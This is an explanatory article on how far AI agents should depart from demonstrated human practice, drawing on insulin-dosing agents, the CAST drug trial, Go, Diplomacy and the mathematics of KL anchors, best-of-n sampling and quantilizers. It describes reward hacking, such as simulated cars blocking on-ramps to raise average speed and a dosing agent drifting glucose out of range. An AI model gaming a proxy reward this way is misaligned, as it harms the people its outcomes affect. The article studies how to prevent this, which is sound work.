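# How Far Should AI Agents Deviate from Demonstrated Human Practice?

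## What counts as deviating from human practice?

An AI agent is a program that takes a series of actions to achieve a goal, such as steering a vehicle, working through a software task or adjusting a drug dose. Developers often train an agent first on records of people doing the same work, then train it further to do the work better, which moves its behavior away from what people do. How far it should deviate, and who should check it along the way, matter for safety as well as performance, because human practice is the best-tested guide to what works but also includes old mistakes.

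### An agent that sets insulin doses

Patients often have high blood glucose on the first day after heart surgery. Insulin lowers it, but too much can disturb the heart's rhythm, damage the brain or kill. Desman, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery*, used the hospital records of 5,228 patients to build GLUCOSE, an agent that recommends an insulin dose every hour based on more than 70 facts about the patient. The clinicians in the records gave 2.2 units an hour on average, and only 2.29% of their doses exceeded 10 units.

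Suppose that such an agent recommends 12 units. Few clinicians ever gave that much. (The example is hypothetical because Desman and colleagues capped GLUCOSE at 10, partly so that a physician would decide on any higher dose.) The agent may have picked out a patient whom clinicians tend to undertreat or found a flaw in the way its training scored results, and nobody can tell which from the dose alone.

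Human practice is a spread of habits, even on a single ward, so it can be described as a policy, the rule by which an agent chooses an action in each situation, usually a set of probabilities. Suppose that of 1,000 recorded patients in nearly the same condition, 600 received 2 units of insulin, 380 received 4, 20 received 8 and none received 12. The clinicians' policy in that situation is 60%, 38%, 2% and zero. The records are demonstrations, and an agent that learns by imitation adjusts its own probabilities until they match, so that it too gives 8 units one time in fifty. In *Insulin4RL*, Frost and Harris (2026) assembled 376,310 real insulin decisions from 12,209 intensive-care patients and trained an imitator on most of them. On patients outside the training set, its doses differed from the clinicians' by 0.61 units an hour on average. It predicted the decision to stop an infusion better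 than the decision to leave one unchanged. Frost and Harris suggest this may be because clinicians vary more in when they do nothing.

Imitating experts means assuming that their performance is the best available. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, criticise this assumption because patients respond so differently to the same drug. Reinforcement learning does not rely on it. The agent tries actions, receives a numerical score for each result, and becomes more likely to choose actions that lead to a higher total. Developers do not let an untrained agent experiment on patients, so Wang and colleagues had theirs practise on a computer model of a patient, learned from records. They kept some imitation in the training to hold doses within a reasonable range. GLUCOSE learned only from a fixed set of records.

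GLUCOSE pursues only its score. It earns 0.2 points for an hour in which blood glucose lies between 140 and 180 milligrams per decilitre. Outside that range, the points fall linearly to −1 at readings of 70 and 220, and stay at −1 beyond them. To discourage large doses, the formula also deducts 0.001 times the square of the dose, so 12 units would lose 0.144 points. Patients and doctors want survival without infection or brain injury, but the formula includes none of these outcomes. It also gives a reading of 65, which is mildly low, the same −1 in the hour it occurs as a reading of 35, which is an emergency.

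A score of this sort is a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for what people want. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give the term an exact meaning. They start from a base policy, the policy to which developers hold an agent close, usually a model trained to imitate demonstrations. A score counts as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward across the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking then means that an agent trained to raise the proxy ends up doing worse, by the true reward, than the base policy did:

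J(π, R) < J(π_base, R)

Here π is the trained policy, R is the true reward, and J is the average reward that a policy collects over time, with later rewards counting for less. A policy counts as hacking only if its true reward falls below a floor, so a merely mediocre agent has not hacked anything. The definition also requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward only in situations the base policy reaches, so a proxy can be badly wrong everywhere else and still qualify. In one of the paper's traffic simulations, the proxy was average speed, a sensible measure of traffic flow when people drive in the usual way. Cars trained to raise it blocked the on-ramps, which sped up highway traffic but left drivers on the ramps waiting indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever block on-ramps, so ordinary driving had not exposed the fault in the measure.

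### Three kinds of deviation

A deviation is an action, or a resulting situation, that is rare or absent in human practice. There are three kinds of deviation, and a safeguard that catches one can miss another.

An agent reweights human practice when it takes a documented but rare action more often than people do. In the invented example, the agent might give 8 units to nine patients in ten, where clinicians gave it to one in fifty. The evidence on 8 units comes from only 20 patients. If none of them suffered a dangerous fall in glucose, the true risk could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). With 600 patients and no such falls, that upper limit would be 0.5%. The 20 patients were also not chosen at random. Frost and Harris warn that clinicians act on things they see at the bedside and never record, so whatever made 8 units safe for those patients may not hold for the rest.

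An agent can also take a novel action, meaning one that nobody took in that situation. The 12 units are an example, and any forecast of their effect has to extrapolate from other doses or other patients. Whether an action counts as rare or absent depends partly on how the data were prepared. Frost and Harris treated every change of more than 5.5 units an hour as an outlier and removed it from their set of labelled decisions, to keep agents to safer adjustments. Some clinicians did make those changes, but an agent that made one would seem unprecedented when compared with the trimmed records.

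An agent trained to imitate humans can still take novel actions. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that an imitator in an unfamiliar situation has too little information to rule out actions its demonstrators would never take, so it must give those actions some probability. A base policy is an estimate of human practice, and it is least accurate in situations with few demonstrations.

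Drift is harder to spot because each step looks ordinary, even though the steps together lead the agent to a situation that nobody reached. Suppose that in any given hour 30% of clinicians would choose the lower of two usual doses. An agent that always chooses the lower dose makes an ordinary choice every hour. Yet if clinicians chose independently each time, twelve low choices in a row would occur in about one of every 1.9 million twelve-hour runs, and in reality a clinician who saw the glucose climbing would usually switch to the higher dose. Laidlaw and colleagues produced this kind of drift in a diabetes simulator, where a proxy reward that counted the cost of insulin led to slightly smaller doses and to glucose far outside the healthy range. They describe the difference using the occupancy measure, which is roughly the share of its time that a policy spends in each situation taking each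 action. Drift can greatly change the occupancy measure while leaving the probabilities of single actions almost unchanged, so a safeguard that compares doses one at a time will tend to miss it.

People drift too, as in "insulin stacking", when staff give successive corrective doses, each reasonable for the latest blood sugar reading, while the earlier ones are still working.

An AI agent can disagree with one clinician without deviating from human practice. To call a dose a deviation, one has to know what many clinicians do in that particular situation. In Desman and colleagues' internal test, the insulin dose GLUCOSE recommended was identical to the clinician's only 27.3% of the time. In the tenth of cases with the widest gap, clinicians gave 5.9 units on average and the agent recommended 1.8, which is close to the average dose for all patients. The gap shows that the agent disagreed with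 the clinician in charge, but not that other clinicians would have found 1.8 units strange for a patient like that. Similarly, 12 units might be routine for someone whose body barely responds to insulin.

Autonomy is separate from deviation, since a tool that only advises can recommend something unheard of and a fully autonomous one can stay within routine for years. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) sorts clinical AI into five levels, from supplying information to managing care adaptively, largely according to who authorises each action. Autonomy and deviation matter most in combination. *FDA Clears DreaMed MODI* (Pennic, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration cleared MODI, an app that adjusts insulin doses for adults with type 2 diabetes who inject insulin. No clinician has to approve each change, so a patient could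 see an unusual dose before a clinician does.

### What closeness preserves and what it costs

The case for staying close to human practice is that there is evidence of its results. When an agent gives 2 units of insulin where clinicians gave the same dose to hundreds of similar patients, its developers can look up what happened to those patients. They don't need a theory of how insulin works, and they don't need to trust the proxy reward.

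An agent that imitates clinicians also learns their mistakes. Many hospitals still rely on sliding-scale insulin, where staff give a corrective dose once glucose is already high and leave the patient's background insulin unchanged. *Update on the perioperative management of diabetes mellitus* (2024) summarises small studies on surgical wards that linked this method to higher glucose and more wound infections than a regimen of scheduled background and mealtime doses. *Technology in the management of diabetes in hospitalised adults* (2024) reports that professional societies discourage the method, partly because of the risk of insulin stacking, and *Screening and management of hospital hyperglycemia in non-critical patients* (2025), from the Brazilian Diabetes Society, rejects using it alone. An agent trained to imitate records from hospitals that use the sliding scale will learn to use it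 too.

The estimated gains from deviating from human practice can look large. On patients from the hospital that supplied the training data, Desman and colleagues estimated an average return of −1.29 for clinicians and 0.0 for their agent, GLUCOSE. On patients from other hospitals, the returns were −1.02 and −0.63. The second comparison is more trustworthy because the researchers trained 200 models and picked GLUCOSE for its result on the first group. Still, both comparisons use the proxy reward, and both of GLUCOSE's returns come from off-policy evaluation, which uses records made under an old policy to estimate how a new one would perform. Frost and Harris, whose reinforcement-learning agents also beat their imitator by this method, caution that it can go wrong on actions outside the data. The estimate is therefore least reliable where the agent departs furthest from practice, which is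 also where any large improvement would have to come from.

Trials on patients provide firmer evidence, but so far only about agents that stay close to human practice. In *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 149 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes to insulin doses recommended by an AI system or set by senior physicians. Glucose was in the target range 76.4% of the time in the AI group and 73.6% in the physicians' group, which shows that the system was not meaningfully worse but not that it was better. Physicians reviewed all 760 of the system's recommendations and adopted 752. Either they deferred to the software or, more plausibly, its doses rarely seemed odd to them. Either way, the trial provides little evidence about the 12-unit dose.

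Cohen and colleagues accept that keeping an agent close to a trusted policy gives up some of what reinforcement learning could achieve, but they still consider it a reasonable way to try to avoid catastrophe. The usual tool is a KL anchor, a penalty or limit on the distance between the agent's probabilities and those of the base policy. Whether the sacrifice is justified depends on how good the copied practice is and how bad a mistake would be, so the answer may differ between dosing insulin and drafting letters. Wherever the limit is set, records cannot show that an untried action is safe, so somebody has to try it first under some kind of supervision.

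### Deviation in medicine

Clinicians have the same difficulty, since a better treatment usually begins as a departure from the accepted one. Standard practice is the care that competent clinicians accept and usually give for a condition. Innovative practice deviates from it to help an individual patient, as when a physician gives 12 units to someone whose glucose has not responded to 8. Research aims at knowledge that will hold for other patients, and it requires research review, meaning prior approval by an ethics committee (called an institutional review board in the United States). The Belmont Report, which drew this boundary for the United States in 1979, based it more on purpose and design than on how unusual the treatment is. A physician who gives the 12 units to help one patient, with no protocol and no general question to answer, may be making a mistake but is not doing research.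 Ying and colleagues' trial was research, even though its doses were ordinary enough for physicians to accept nearly all of them. It set out to learn whether the system worked, so ethics committees at all three hospitals approved the study and every participant gave written consent.

Medicine is a more useful comparison for AI agents than other professions that let their members depart from custom, because it has written rules on deviation and a bad departure can kill the patient. The profession has also debated those rules for about fifty years, leaving a record of where they worked and where they failed.

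## How good is the practice that agents copy?

The records that an imitating agent would learn from include sliding-scale insulin, a practice known to be faulty. Nobody knows how many other faulty practices they include, because clinicians seldom run trials of treatments they already trust, and those treatments often fail when tested.

### How often trials overturn established care

A medical reversal occurs when a study shows that an established practice works no better than a lesser or older one. *A decade of reversal* (Prasad et al., 2013) reviewed all 2,044 original articles that one leading medical journal published from 2001 to 2010. Of the 363 articles that tested an established practice, 146 (40%) reversed it, 138 (38%) supported it and 79 were inconclusive.

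The 40% figure can't be extended to all of medicine, because researchers tend to test practices that somebody already doubts, and a leading journal has reason to favour surprising results. A larger study, *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019), found a lower rate. It covered 3,017 trials published between 2003 and 2017 and counted 396 reversals, after dropping 19 candidates that systematic reviews contradicted. Those reversals are 13% of all the trials, but 24% of the 1,644 that tested established practices rather than new ones. For cancer medicine, *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* counts 64 reversals among 495 trials of established practice, or 13%.

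Many reversed treatments mostly wasted effort. National stroke guidelines recommended thigh-length compression stockings to prevent blood clots in the leg. Herrera-Perez and colleagues describe a trial in which 10% of stroke patients with stockings developed clots, compared with 10.5% of those without. Adverse events affected 5% of patients with stockings and 1% of those without. An agent trained on stroke-ward records would have ordered the stockings, and its developers would have seen nothing wrong, since its patients would have had clots at the usual rate.

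Prasad and colleagues also examined 981 articles that tested a new practice. In 756 of them (77%), the new practice did better than the existing one. But laboratory work and smaller studies usually rule out many rival treatments before one reaches a large trial, and journals publish successes more readily than failures. The 77% figure is therefore a poor guide to the success rate of untested ideas that an agent comes up with while treating a patient.

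### The drugs that suppressed extra heartbeats

After a heart attack, some patients have frequent extra beats that start in the lower chambers of the heart, a warning sign of sudden death. Several drugs suppress these beats, so doctors prescribed them without verified evidence that they prevented sudden death, according to the Japanese *JCS/JHRS 2020 Guideline on Pharmacotherapy of Cardiac Arrhythmias*.

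The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested the assumption. According to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, a copy of the registry entry, 27 centres began assigning patients in June 1987 and planned to include 4,400. According to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010), patients had survived a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra heartbeats an hour, with few or no symptoms from them. Doctors first gave each patient a drug openly to see whether it suppressed the extra beats, which was how they judged treatment in everyday practice. Only patients whose extra beats were suppressed entered the main trial, which randomly assigned them the drug or a placebo without telling them or their doctors which.

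In April 1989 the investigators stopped two of the three drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients were dying. The encainide comparison had 432 patients on the drug and 425 on placebo, and the flecainide comparison had 323 and 318. The Heart Rhythm Society, in *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 1989*, gives the combined deaths after an average of ten months:

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
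|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Deaths from other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Deaths from other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The drugs caused roughly one extra death for every 21 patients who took them. The investigators kept testing the third drug, moricizine, until August 1991, when they stopped that part of the trial early too because of excess deaths.

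Individual doctors could hardly have noticed the extra deaths. A doctor who treated 20 such patients for ten months would see, on average, 1.7 deaths with the drugs and 0.7 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Milder complications wouldn't have alerted doctors either, because fainting, heart failure and repeat heart attacks were about equally common in both groups. Meanwhile, the treatment kept appearing to work on the heart monitor.

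An agent that imitated cardiologists' records from 1988 would have prescribed these drugs. An agent trained by reinforcement learning with the suppression of extra heartbeats as its proxy reward would have prescribed them too, probably more consistently than any doctor. CAST therefore shows the danger of copying human practice and, equally, of departing from it to pursue a convenient score. Withholding the drugs was the deviation that saved lives, and researchers discovered this only by counting deaths and comparing them with a placebo group.

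Even the correction may have gone too far. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (2026) argues that the trial justified a warning for patients like those it enrolled, but that people later applied its result to other heart conditions without direct evidence. An agent that learns from records made after 1989 may avoid flecainide in kinds of patients in whom nobody tested it.

### Learning without human examples

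People developed their practice in the board game Go over thousands of years, and a computer program overturned parts of it in days. DeepMind трained the first version of the program, AlphaGo, to copy 100,000 games by strong amateurs and then had it play against itself, Quanta Magazine (2017) reports. In March 2016 a later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles.

Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games and started from the rules alone. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes how it learned. A neural network gives each possible move in a position a probability and estimates who will win. A search then follows the promising moves several turns ahead, which usually yields better choices than the network's first guess. Training adjusts the network to match the search's choices and predict the winner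 of each game, and the improved network makes the next search stronger. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, the program won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee.

Part of that margin came from a better network design, so two other comparisons are more informative. Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design on expert human games. It predicted professionals' moves more accurately than the self-taught network, but the self-taught network beat it within the first 24 hours of training. After 40 days of training, a second AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Master, a program with the same kind of algorithm that also used human games and hand-built features, by 89 games to 11. Human players still had much of the game right, since self-play rediscovered many of the corner sequences that professionals use before it settled on variants that nobody had known.

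An agent trained by imitation can end up better or worse than the people it copies. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) note in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* that programs trained to copy weak chess players seem to play better than those players, because individual mistakes average out. Programs trained to copy strong players play worse than those players. A likely reason is that strong players look far ahead, and a program that copies only their moves does not learn to do the same.

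Silver and Sutton (2025) generalize the lesson of Go in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They write that an agent trained on human thinking from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained on thinking from 300 years ago by Newton's mechanics. People moved past each of these views by experimenting, and Silver and Sutton think agents must do the same. They also object to having experts score an agent's actions in advance, because an expert will mark down a good strategy that he or she doesn't appreciate. They prefer "grounded" rewards, which are measured consequences such as exam results or, for a health assistant, resting heart rate and hours of sleep.

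Mathematics has since provided strong evidence for their view. In summer 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model solved ten problems whose main questions had gone at least a decade without progress. One problem that Mowshowitz lists in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* concerns coloured triangles. If you join every pair of points in a set with a line and give each line one of a fixed number of colours, a large enough set must contain three points that form a triangle of a single colour. The model proved that the number of points needed grows faster than exponentially as the number of colours rises, resolving a question posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. OpenAI published formal versions of its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

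Unlike AlphaGo Zero, the model had learned from human mathematics, but it had no human solution to copy. People had looked for one. Yuen (2026), in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, recalls spending a couple of years of graduate school on another of the ten problems.

### Why patients are harder than proofs

OpenAI said each solution cost under $2,000, according to the programmer Willison (2026), who points out that the company did not say how many problems it had spent that much on and failed to solve. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, confirmed that there were failures. The number of failures hardly matters in mathematics, because a wrong proof fails the check without hurting anyone, and a proof that passes is sound however many attempts failed before it. In medicine, every failed attempt involves a patient, and a list of successes without the failures would mislead anyone who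 had to choose a treatment.

Results also came much faster for AlphaGo Zero than for CAST. During its first three days, AlphaGo Zero finished about 19 games a second, and the rules decided each winner, while CAST took 22 months to answer one question about two drugs.

Treatment results are also noisy, because some patients die on a good treatment and most survive a bad one. CAST detected the harm relatively soon because the drugs more than doubled the death rate. If they had raised it from 3.5% to 4.5%, a trial would have needed about 6,000 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the harm. An agent that learned from its own patients would also need large numbers of them to detect a harm that small, and it could not rerun a fatal case with a different dose to see whether the patient would have survived.

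Insulin dosing falls in between. Blood glucose responds within hours, but infections and deaths show up much later and have many causes. Simulating a patient gives results even faster, but they can be no better than the model used.

Silver and Sutton acknowledge that trials of a new drug "cannot be completed overnight" and suggest that this may usefully slow AI's self-improvement. They expect developers to correct a faulty reward step by step, as people show concern about what the agent is doing. This is less convincing for medicine, because trial and error can correct a reward only if the errors are visible and people survive them. The extra heartbeats in CAST were also a grounded measurement, taken directly from the patient's heart, and patients on the drugs had no more of the milder complications that might have prompted concern.

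### When others have to anticipate the agent

Go has one opponent and no partners. In games where players need one another's help, agents that ignored human examples did badly with people.

The best evidence comes from Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. Players write their orders in secret, and all orders take effect at once. They can seldom win without help from rivals, but in the "no-press" version they may not talk, so they must infer one another's intentions from their moves. In a draw, players split one point, with larger shares for those who hold more centres. Seven equally good players would average 14.3% each.

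*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play. In a two-player version of Diplomacy, where cooperation plays no part, DORA averaged 87% over 26 games against top human players. In the full game, it scored only 11.0% against six copies of SearchBot, an agent built on human games. A lone SearchBot scored just 1.1% against six DORAs, so DORA's low score was not simply due to weak play. Two versions of DORA that differed only in their random seed had each learned to play well with copies of itself, but did badly among copies of the other.

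Suppose two players want to attack a third. One unit has to attack while the other supports it, and the support counts only if it names the exact move. Either unit could attack, so if the players have learned different habits, both may attack or both may offer support. The plan then fails, even though each habit works well among players who share it. Jacob and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car at a four-way stop, where the car needs to follow the local custom about who goes first, however good a rule it has worked out on its own.

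Human practice contains both conventions and mistakes, and demonstrations aren't labeled as one or the other. Prescribing the CAST drugs was a mistake, and they would have killed patients no matter how many doctors prescribed them. A convention, however, is right because others follow it, so an agent that tries to improve on one alone makes things worse. For example, if an agent on a hospital ward orders a large insulin dose at an hour when nurses don't expect one, nobody may have planned the glucose check that should follow.

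Jacob and colleagues built piKL, a Diplomacy agent that looks ahead for strong moves but is penalized for straying from a model of human play, a form of KL anchor. In games among agents drawn from a varied pool, the human model alone averaged 7.9%, search without an anchor 31.3%, and search with a mild anchor 32.9%. The last two figures are close, so the mild anchor did not weaken the agent's play, and the anchored agent was also clearly better at predicting what human players would do.

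A later version, DiL-piKL, plans for a mixture of players, some tied closely to human habits and others freer. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, combined it with self-play to train two agents called Diplodocus. They then ran a tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants. Each game had six people and one agent, and the people did not know which player was the agent. The ranks are among the 43 participants, human or not, who played at least five games:

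| Agent | Training | Average score (± standard error) | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with a stronger human anchor | 27% ± 4 | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play with a weaker human anchor | 26% ± 4 | 3 |
| BRBot | Practice against imitated humans, no anchor on its own moves | 23% ± 4 | 6 |
| DORA | Self-play only | 13% ± 3 | 32 |

Each agent played 50 games, so the margins of error are wide. Bakhtin and colleagues caution that the results do not prove that Diplodocus is better than the best human players, or clearly distinguish its performance from BRBot's. DORA's deficit is larger and fits its earlier results. Three expert players reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which, and each chose a Diplodocus agent as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

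BRBot complicates the case for staying close to human play, because it did fairly well with nothing anchoring its own moves there, apparently because it had practised among imitated humans. Diplodocus also assumed that others might play much as people do, but it chose its own moves under the weakest anchor in the range, except on the first turn. Knowing human habits may have helped these agents with people more than following those habits did. Agents can lose that knowledge during self-play, as each round of training moves them a little further from human play. To prevent this, *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), which studied the cooperative card game Hanabi, kept the same model of human play as the anchor throughout training.

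### Where deviation has paid

Agents have gained most from departing from human practice where they could fail many times with little harm and were scored on the goal itself, such as a won game or a valid proof. The right score matters more than the ability to fail safely. If an agent had been scored on suppressing irregular heartbeats, fast feedback would have taught it to prescribe flecainide sooner, even though the drug increased deaths among patients who had had a heart attack. Where other people have to respond to what an agent does, the agent also needs to know what they expect.

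Treatment rarely offers these conditions, so medical researchers run trials that measure the outcomes that matter and include a comparison group. Trials take time, and some of the patients in them receive the worse treatment.

Where failure would do serious harm, an agent can try new behaviour somewhat more safely if it has a safe policy to return to. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) present SOOPER, an algorithm that tries new behaviour but hands control back to a cautious policy whenever the predicted harm would exceed a set limit. They prove that it stays within the limit with high probability, provided that the cautious policy is safe and the agent's estimates of its own uncertainty are sound. The agent must also be able to predict and measure the harm. An agent that counted extra heartbeats as the harm would have had no reason to take a CAST patient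 off the drug, because the drug reduced extra heartbeats even though it increased deaths.

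## How does a penalty on deviation, the KL anchor, work?

SOOPER can hand back control only if it can predict harm. A KL anchor needs only a base policy, because it penalises every shift of probability away from that policy, even if nobody has thought of a reason the shift might be dangerous.

### The penalty and its solution

KL divergence, named after the statisticians Kullback and Leibler, measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. For a trained policy π and a base policy π_base in a single situation, it is

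KL(π ‖ π_base) = Σ π(a) ln[π(a) / π_base(a)]

where the sum runs over all actions a. For each action, take the natural logarithm of the ratio by which its probability has changed. Then average those logarithms, weighting each action by how often the trained policy takes it. The result, in units called nats, is zero if the two policies are identical and positive otherwise.

Training with a KL anchor looks for the policy that maximises

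average proxy reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_base)

The coefficient β (beta) is the price of one nat, in units of reward. The best policy has an exact formula:

π*(a) = π_base(a) × exp(r(a)/β) / Z

Here r(a) is the proxy reward for action a, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) substitutes the formula into the objective, which becomes β ln Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*). The first term is the same for every policy. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best choice.

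Suppose that clinicians give treatment A to 90% of patients with some condition, B to 9% and C to 1%, and that the proxy reward is 0 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C. At β = 1, the formula leaves A's probability alone, multiplies B's by e (about 2.72) and multiplies C's by e² (about 7.39). The products are 0.900, 0.245 and 0.074, which add up to 1.219. Dividing by that total gives 0.74, 0.20 and 0.06. A lower β moves the policy further:

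| Policy | A | B | C | Average proxy reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0 |
| β = 1 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| β = 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.84 | 1.81 | 3.67 |

With no penalty, the best policy would give everyone C. Its KL divergence from the base policy would be ln(1/0.01), or 4.6 nats. In general, making an event certain when its base probability is p requires a divergence of at least ln(1/p) nats. The agent achieves that minimum if it keeps the base policy's proportions among the actions that bring the event about and drops the rest. At β = 1, giving everyone C would earn 2 points and incur a penalty of 4.6, which is worse than not training at all. At β = 0.25, the penalty would be only 1.15, so giving everyone C would be better than not training.

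An action with a base probability of zero stays at zero, because the reward can only multiply that probability. None of the 1,000 patients in the earlier insulin example received 12 units, so an agent anchored to exactly those frequencies could never give that dose. But a language model, the usual base policy today, gives practically every possible output some probability. If such a model gave the 12-unit dose a probability of one in a million, making the dose certain would result in a KL divergence of 13.8 nats, so the penalty would be large but finite.

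How strict a given β is depends on the scale of the reward, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. A β of 0.01 may be strict in one project and negligible in another.

For tasks marked simply right or wrong, the formula predicts how much an agent can improve. If a correct answer earns 1 point and β is 0.5, an agent whose base model solves a problem half the time will solve it 88% of the time after training. A 1% success rate rises to 7%, and a problem that the base model never solves stays unsolved. Anchored training therefore makes an agent more reliable at tasks the base model already solves occasionally.

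### Direction and duration

Swapping the two policies in the definition gives a different number. The usual version averages over the trained agent's actions, so actions that people rarely take can increase it sharply. If an agent copies clinicians for 95% of patients and gives the other 5% a dose of 12 units, which no clinician ever gave, the divergence is infinite. Averaging over the clinicians' actions instead gives only 0.05 nats, because the new dose never enters the sum. If an agent adds no new doses but stops giving one that clinicians gave to 2% of patients, the divergence is 0.02 nats in the usual direction and infinite in the other.

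The usual direction of the KL penalty therefore discourages new actions but does little to prevent the loss of old ones. Ordinary imitation training uses the other direction, which penalises an imitator for missing anything in the demonstrations. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this second direction in reinforcement learning for robots. Its penalty keeps demonstrated movements available but adds no special penalty for movements that nobody demonstrated.

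Other measures of distance protect less well against rare disasters. Cohen and colleagues consider total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two policies give to the same event. A limit of 0.05 on that distance would let a policy give 5% of patients the 12 units that clinicians never gave. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit, only actions that maximise the proxy reward gain probability, and these are the most suspect if the proxy is flawed.

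Divergence adds up over a series of actions. In the earlier example of drift, an agent always chose the lower of two usual insulin doses, as 30% of clinicians would in any given hour. The agent therefore diverges from their practice by ln(1/0.3), or 1.2 nats, each hour. A limit of 1.5 nats per decision would never stop it. But the total over twelve hours is 14.4 nats, so a limit of 10 nats for the whole period would force the agent to choose the higher dose some of the time.

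The way developers add up the divergence can hide this. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), which describes a language model for research on catalysts, divides the penalty by the number of tokens (the word fragments the model produces one at a time), so at the same penalty, an answer ten times as long can deviate ten times as much in total. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to consider the total instead. Even a total that looks small can allow a large change in behavior. Ten nats are enough for a model to always do something that the base policy does once in 22,026 conversations.

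Cohen and colleagues also had trouble with a per-token penalty of fixed weight. Once their agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty became too small to matter, and when they increased the weight, the agent never started learning. They replaced the penalty with a network design that cannot exceed a set limit on total deviation over the whole conversation.

### A Bayesian reading

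*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) points out that the formula for the best policy has the same form as Bayes' rule. The base policy is the prior belief, exp(r/β) is the strength of the evidence, and the anchored policy is the updated belief. In the three-treatment example at β = 1, the evidence from the proxy reward multiplies the odds of C over A by 7.4, raising them from 1:90 to about 1:12.

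Korbak and colleagues use this to explain why an anchor helps even if the reward is perfect. Without one, a language model's best policy is to produce the single highest-scoring text every time, so a model asked for stories would always tell the same one. They call this distribution collapse. Researchers have seen milder forms in translation, summarising and dialogue, where the text became repetitive and less fluent.

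In the Bayesian reading, developers who choose a lower β assume that the proxy reward is stronger evidence against established practice. Ideally, the strength of that evidence would depend on how accurate the proxy is for each action. The standard penalty applies the same β to every action, so a point of reward counts as much for a dose with 20 recorded patients as for a dose with 600. Korbak and colleagues concede that their account gives little help in choosing β.

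The formula describes where training would end if it ran to completion, but developers usually stop earlier. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), adding the penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping once the divergence reaches a chosen threshold. The paper cites evidence that, at the same divergence, the penalty yields more proxy reward but no more true reward.

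### Best-of-n and quantilizers

Developers can also deviate from a base policy without further training by using best-of-n sampling, which draws n actions from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. With ten draws in the three-treatment example, this method selects C whenever it appears at least once, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. It selects B 55.6% of the time and A 34.9%. The average reward is 0.75 at a divergence of 0.90 nats. The anchored policy at β = 0.5 has an average reward of 0.83 at almost the same divergence, as expected, because its formula maximizes reward for a given divergence.

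*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) cites a general ceiling on the divergence of best-of-n, ln n − (n − 1)/n. For ten draws it is 1.40 nats. The example stays below that because several draws are often the same treatment. The ceiling rises slowly, to 5.9 nats at 1,000 draws, but the method still becomes more prone to exploit a flawed proxy as n grows. The paper also studies a softer version that picks among the n draws at random, favouring those with higher rewards. In the paper's analysis and experiments, this reduces the exploitation, especially when the proxy is poor.

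A quantilizer ranks the base policy's actions by proxy reward and samples from the top fraction q, keeping their relative probabilities. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety non-profit, published the idea in 2016. In the example, B and C together make up exactly the top tenth, so a quantilizer with q = 0.1 gives B to 90% of patients, C to 10% and A to nobody. Its KL divergence from the base policy is ln 10, or 2.3 nats.

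A quantilizer is attractive because it guarantees a limit on harm, since it never takes any action more than 1/q times as often as the base policy does. If clinicians' usual practice seriously harms one patient in 1,000, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 harms at most one in 100, even if all the harm comes from the top tenth. The limit holds without anyone specifying the harm in advance. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which summarises Taylor's results, adds that no other strategy with an equally low limit on harm earns more proxy reward. Best-of-n has a similar limit. Ten draws can raise any harm at most tenfold, because an action cannot be chosen unless it is drawn.

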